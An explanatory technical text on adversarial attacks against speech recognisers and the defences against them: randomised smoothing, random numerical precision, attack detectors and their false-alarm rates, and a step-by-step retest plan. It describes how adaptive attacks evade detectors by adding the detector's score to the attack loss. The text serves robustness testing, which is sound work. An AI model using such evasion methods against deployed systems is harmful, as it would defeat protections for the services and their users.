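An attack that a paper calls "adaptive" is not necessarily strong. *Trade offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the advantage of a moderate number of code lists persisted under adaptive attacks, but it largely disappeared under the stronger attack in the same team's other codec study.

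### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Random noise can give a real guarantee if the system combines many noisy runs. In *randomised smoothing*, the system makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

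can change it. This guarantee is called a *certificate*.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the recording. Adding $\delta$ moves the whole cloud, and the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the winning answer keeps a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is above one half whenever $\|\delta\|_2<R$. The certificate therefore covers every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It guarantees that the answer won't change, but the answer may have been wrong to begin with.

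The system has to estimate $p$. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, $p$ is at least 99.7% at 95% confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.997)$ is 2.75. For ten seconds of speech at a level of 0.1, with smoothing noise at an SNR of 20 dB, $R$ is 0.0275, so the certificate covers only perturbations with an SNR above 63 dB. To cover every perturbation above 40 dB with the same $p$, the system would need smoothing noise about 3 dB louder than the speech, and would still have to give the same answer almost every time.

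The budget is a limit on the length of $\delta$, so it excludes many harmless changes. Delaying this recording by a tenth of a second produces a difference of length 57, about 2,000 times the certified limit. Filters, codecs and speed changes usually exceed the limit too, so a certificate can't replace the corruption tests.

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) applies smoothing to speech recognisers, where voting is harder because noisy copies can produce many different transcripts. If a recogniser gets each word right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all of a 20-word sentence right 36% of the time. Even if the correct transcript is the most common, it then receives less than the half of the votes that the certificate requires.

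Smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies of a recording takes 1,000 times as much computing. It also means the system always works in noise. If a recording has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, adding noise equal in power to the background noise lowers it to 17 dB. Smoothing therefore usually needs noise-augmented training as well, which helps the system cope with the added noise.

### Changing the numerical precision

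*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* uses a source of randomness that requires less computation. Neural networks can calculate with 32-bit numbers or with either of two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which round differently. The defence picks one of the three formats at random for each recording. Rounding rarely alters the transcript of clean speech, but it can disrupt a perturbation that an attacker calculated for one format.

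The table gives results for three of the English recognisers, each attacked in the format used to train it.

| Recogniser and training format | Clean WER, fixed format | Clean WER, random format | Exact target, fixed format | Exact target, random format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, 32-bit | 2.0% | 2.0% | 100% | 61% |
| Sequence-to-sequence, FP16 | 2.9% | 3.8% | 99% | 34% |
| Whisper, 32-bit | 2.0% | 2.0% | 100% | 56% |

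The defence barely reduces most models' performance on clean speech, but an attacker still has a good chance of success. The defence chooses the attacker's own format one time in three, so an attack that always works in that format succeeds at least a third of the time. If the attacker can submit the recording five times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at least 87%.

The study measures WER under attack only against the attacker's sentence. For the CTC model, this WER was 11% with random formats, so most of the attacker's words were still in the output. Testing whether the recogniser recovered what the speaker said requires the WER against the true transcript, because a high WER against the attacker's sentence would not show this.

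An adaptive attacker can average the loss over all three formats. On German CTC models, this attack produced the exact target every time, at segmental SNRs only 1 to 2.4 dB lower than those of the ordinary attack.

### Detecting attacks

A detector checks for signs of an attack without changing the recogniser. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* transcribes each recording in all three formats and uses the average WER between the transcripts as a score. The detector flags the recording if its score is unusual compared with scores for clean speech.

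DistriBlock, an earlier detector that the study uses for comparison, measures how uncertain the recogniser is. At each step $t$, the recogniser gives every possible token $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$, and the detector averages the entropy over the $T$ steps:

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The entropy is near zero when the recogniser gives almost all the probability to one token at each step, and higher when it spreads the probability over several. This score takes little computation but requires the token probabilities, which many online services don't return.

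The table gives AUROCs for a German CTC model. The adaptive attacks targeted the detector as well as the recogniser.

| Detector | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Segmental SNR of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between formats | 0.92 | 0.48 | 18.0 dB |
| Entropy (DistriBlock) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 14.5 dB |
| Both scores | 0.99 | 0.63 | 8.8 dB |
| Entropy in all three formats | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.5 dB |

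Combining scores forced the adaptive attacker to add much more noise. The study concludes that this makes the attack easy to detect, which is true for a human listener. But the last detector did no better than guessing, so an automatic service would gain nothing unless it could reject loud noise some other way.

None of these detection tests used recordings with added noise. This is a serious gap, because either detector could flag a recording from a bad telephone line as an attack. Noise makes a recogniser less certain, which should raise its entropy. It may also leave two words almost equally likely, so that a small rounding difference decides between them.

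The clean recordings used to set the detector give little information about this. For one Whisper model, the format score had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 1.57 on what appear to be 200 recordings. A single recording scoring 22, with all the others scoring zero, would produce those values.

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 recordings a day, of which 3,000 are noisy and one is an attack. If the detector flags 1% of the clean recordings and 15% of the noisy ones, staff will have to check about 520 false alarms a day to find one attack. An AUROC measured on clean speech would not show this problem.

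### The retest

To get past a detector, the attacker only has to keep its score $D$ below the alarm threshold $\tau$. A rebuilt targeted attack can therefore minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y_t\big)+\beta\max\big(0,\;D(x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight the search gives to evasion. If the score comes from finished transcripts, as with differences between formats, it has no useful gradient, and the attacker needs a smooth substitute. Other defences need other changes.

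| Defence | What the rebuilt attack needs |
|---|---|
| Noise-augmented training | Gradients from the retrained model |
| Adversarial training | Gradients from the retrained model, and more steps than the attack used in training |
| Filter, denoiser or codec | Gradients through the processing, with a smooth substitute where the true gradient is zero |
| Randomised smoothing | An average over many draws of noise, with success counted on the final vote |
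| Random precision | An average over all the formats |
| Detector | The detector's score in the loss |

The tester can then proceed in this order:

1. Freeze the defended system, including the detector's threshold, and use the same recordings as in the original tests.
2. Measure WER on clean speech, the time per recording, and the share of clean recordings that the detector flags.
3. Repeat every corruption test at every severity, with some noises that the developer did not use in training. Report the WER itself as well as the WER degradation.
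4. Run the old adversarial recordings unchanged. If they still work, the defence has failed. If they don't, continue, because this covers only attackers who don't know about the defence.
5. Rebuild the white-box attack around the defence and check it for the signs of a weak search. For a random defence, run each finished recording several times and report success on the first attempt and within ten.
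6. Repeat the black-box attacks on the whole system, including a transfer attack from a substitute with the same defence. If the developer retrained the system on failures found by a search, run the search again from the start.
7. Count the detector's alarms on the corrupted recordings from step 3, separately for each condition. Then add ordinary noise to the new attacks and check whether the detector still finds those that work.

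The developer may have to raise the detector's threshold after step 7. A higher threshold makes evasion easier, so the tester has to repeat step 5 with the new threshold before reporting any protection against attack.
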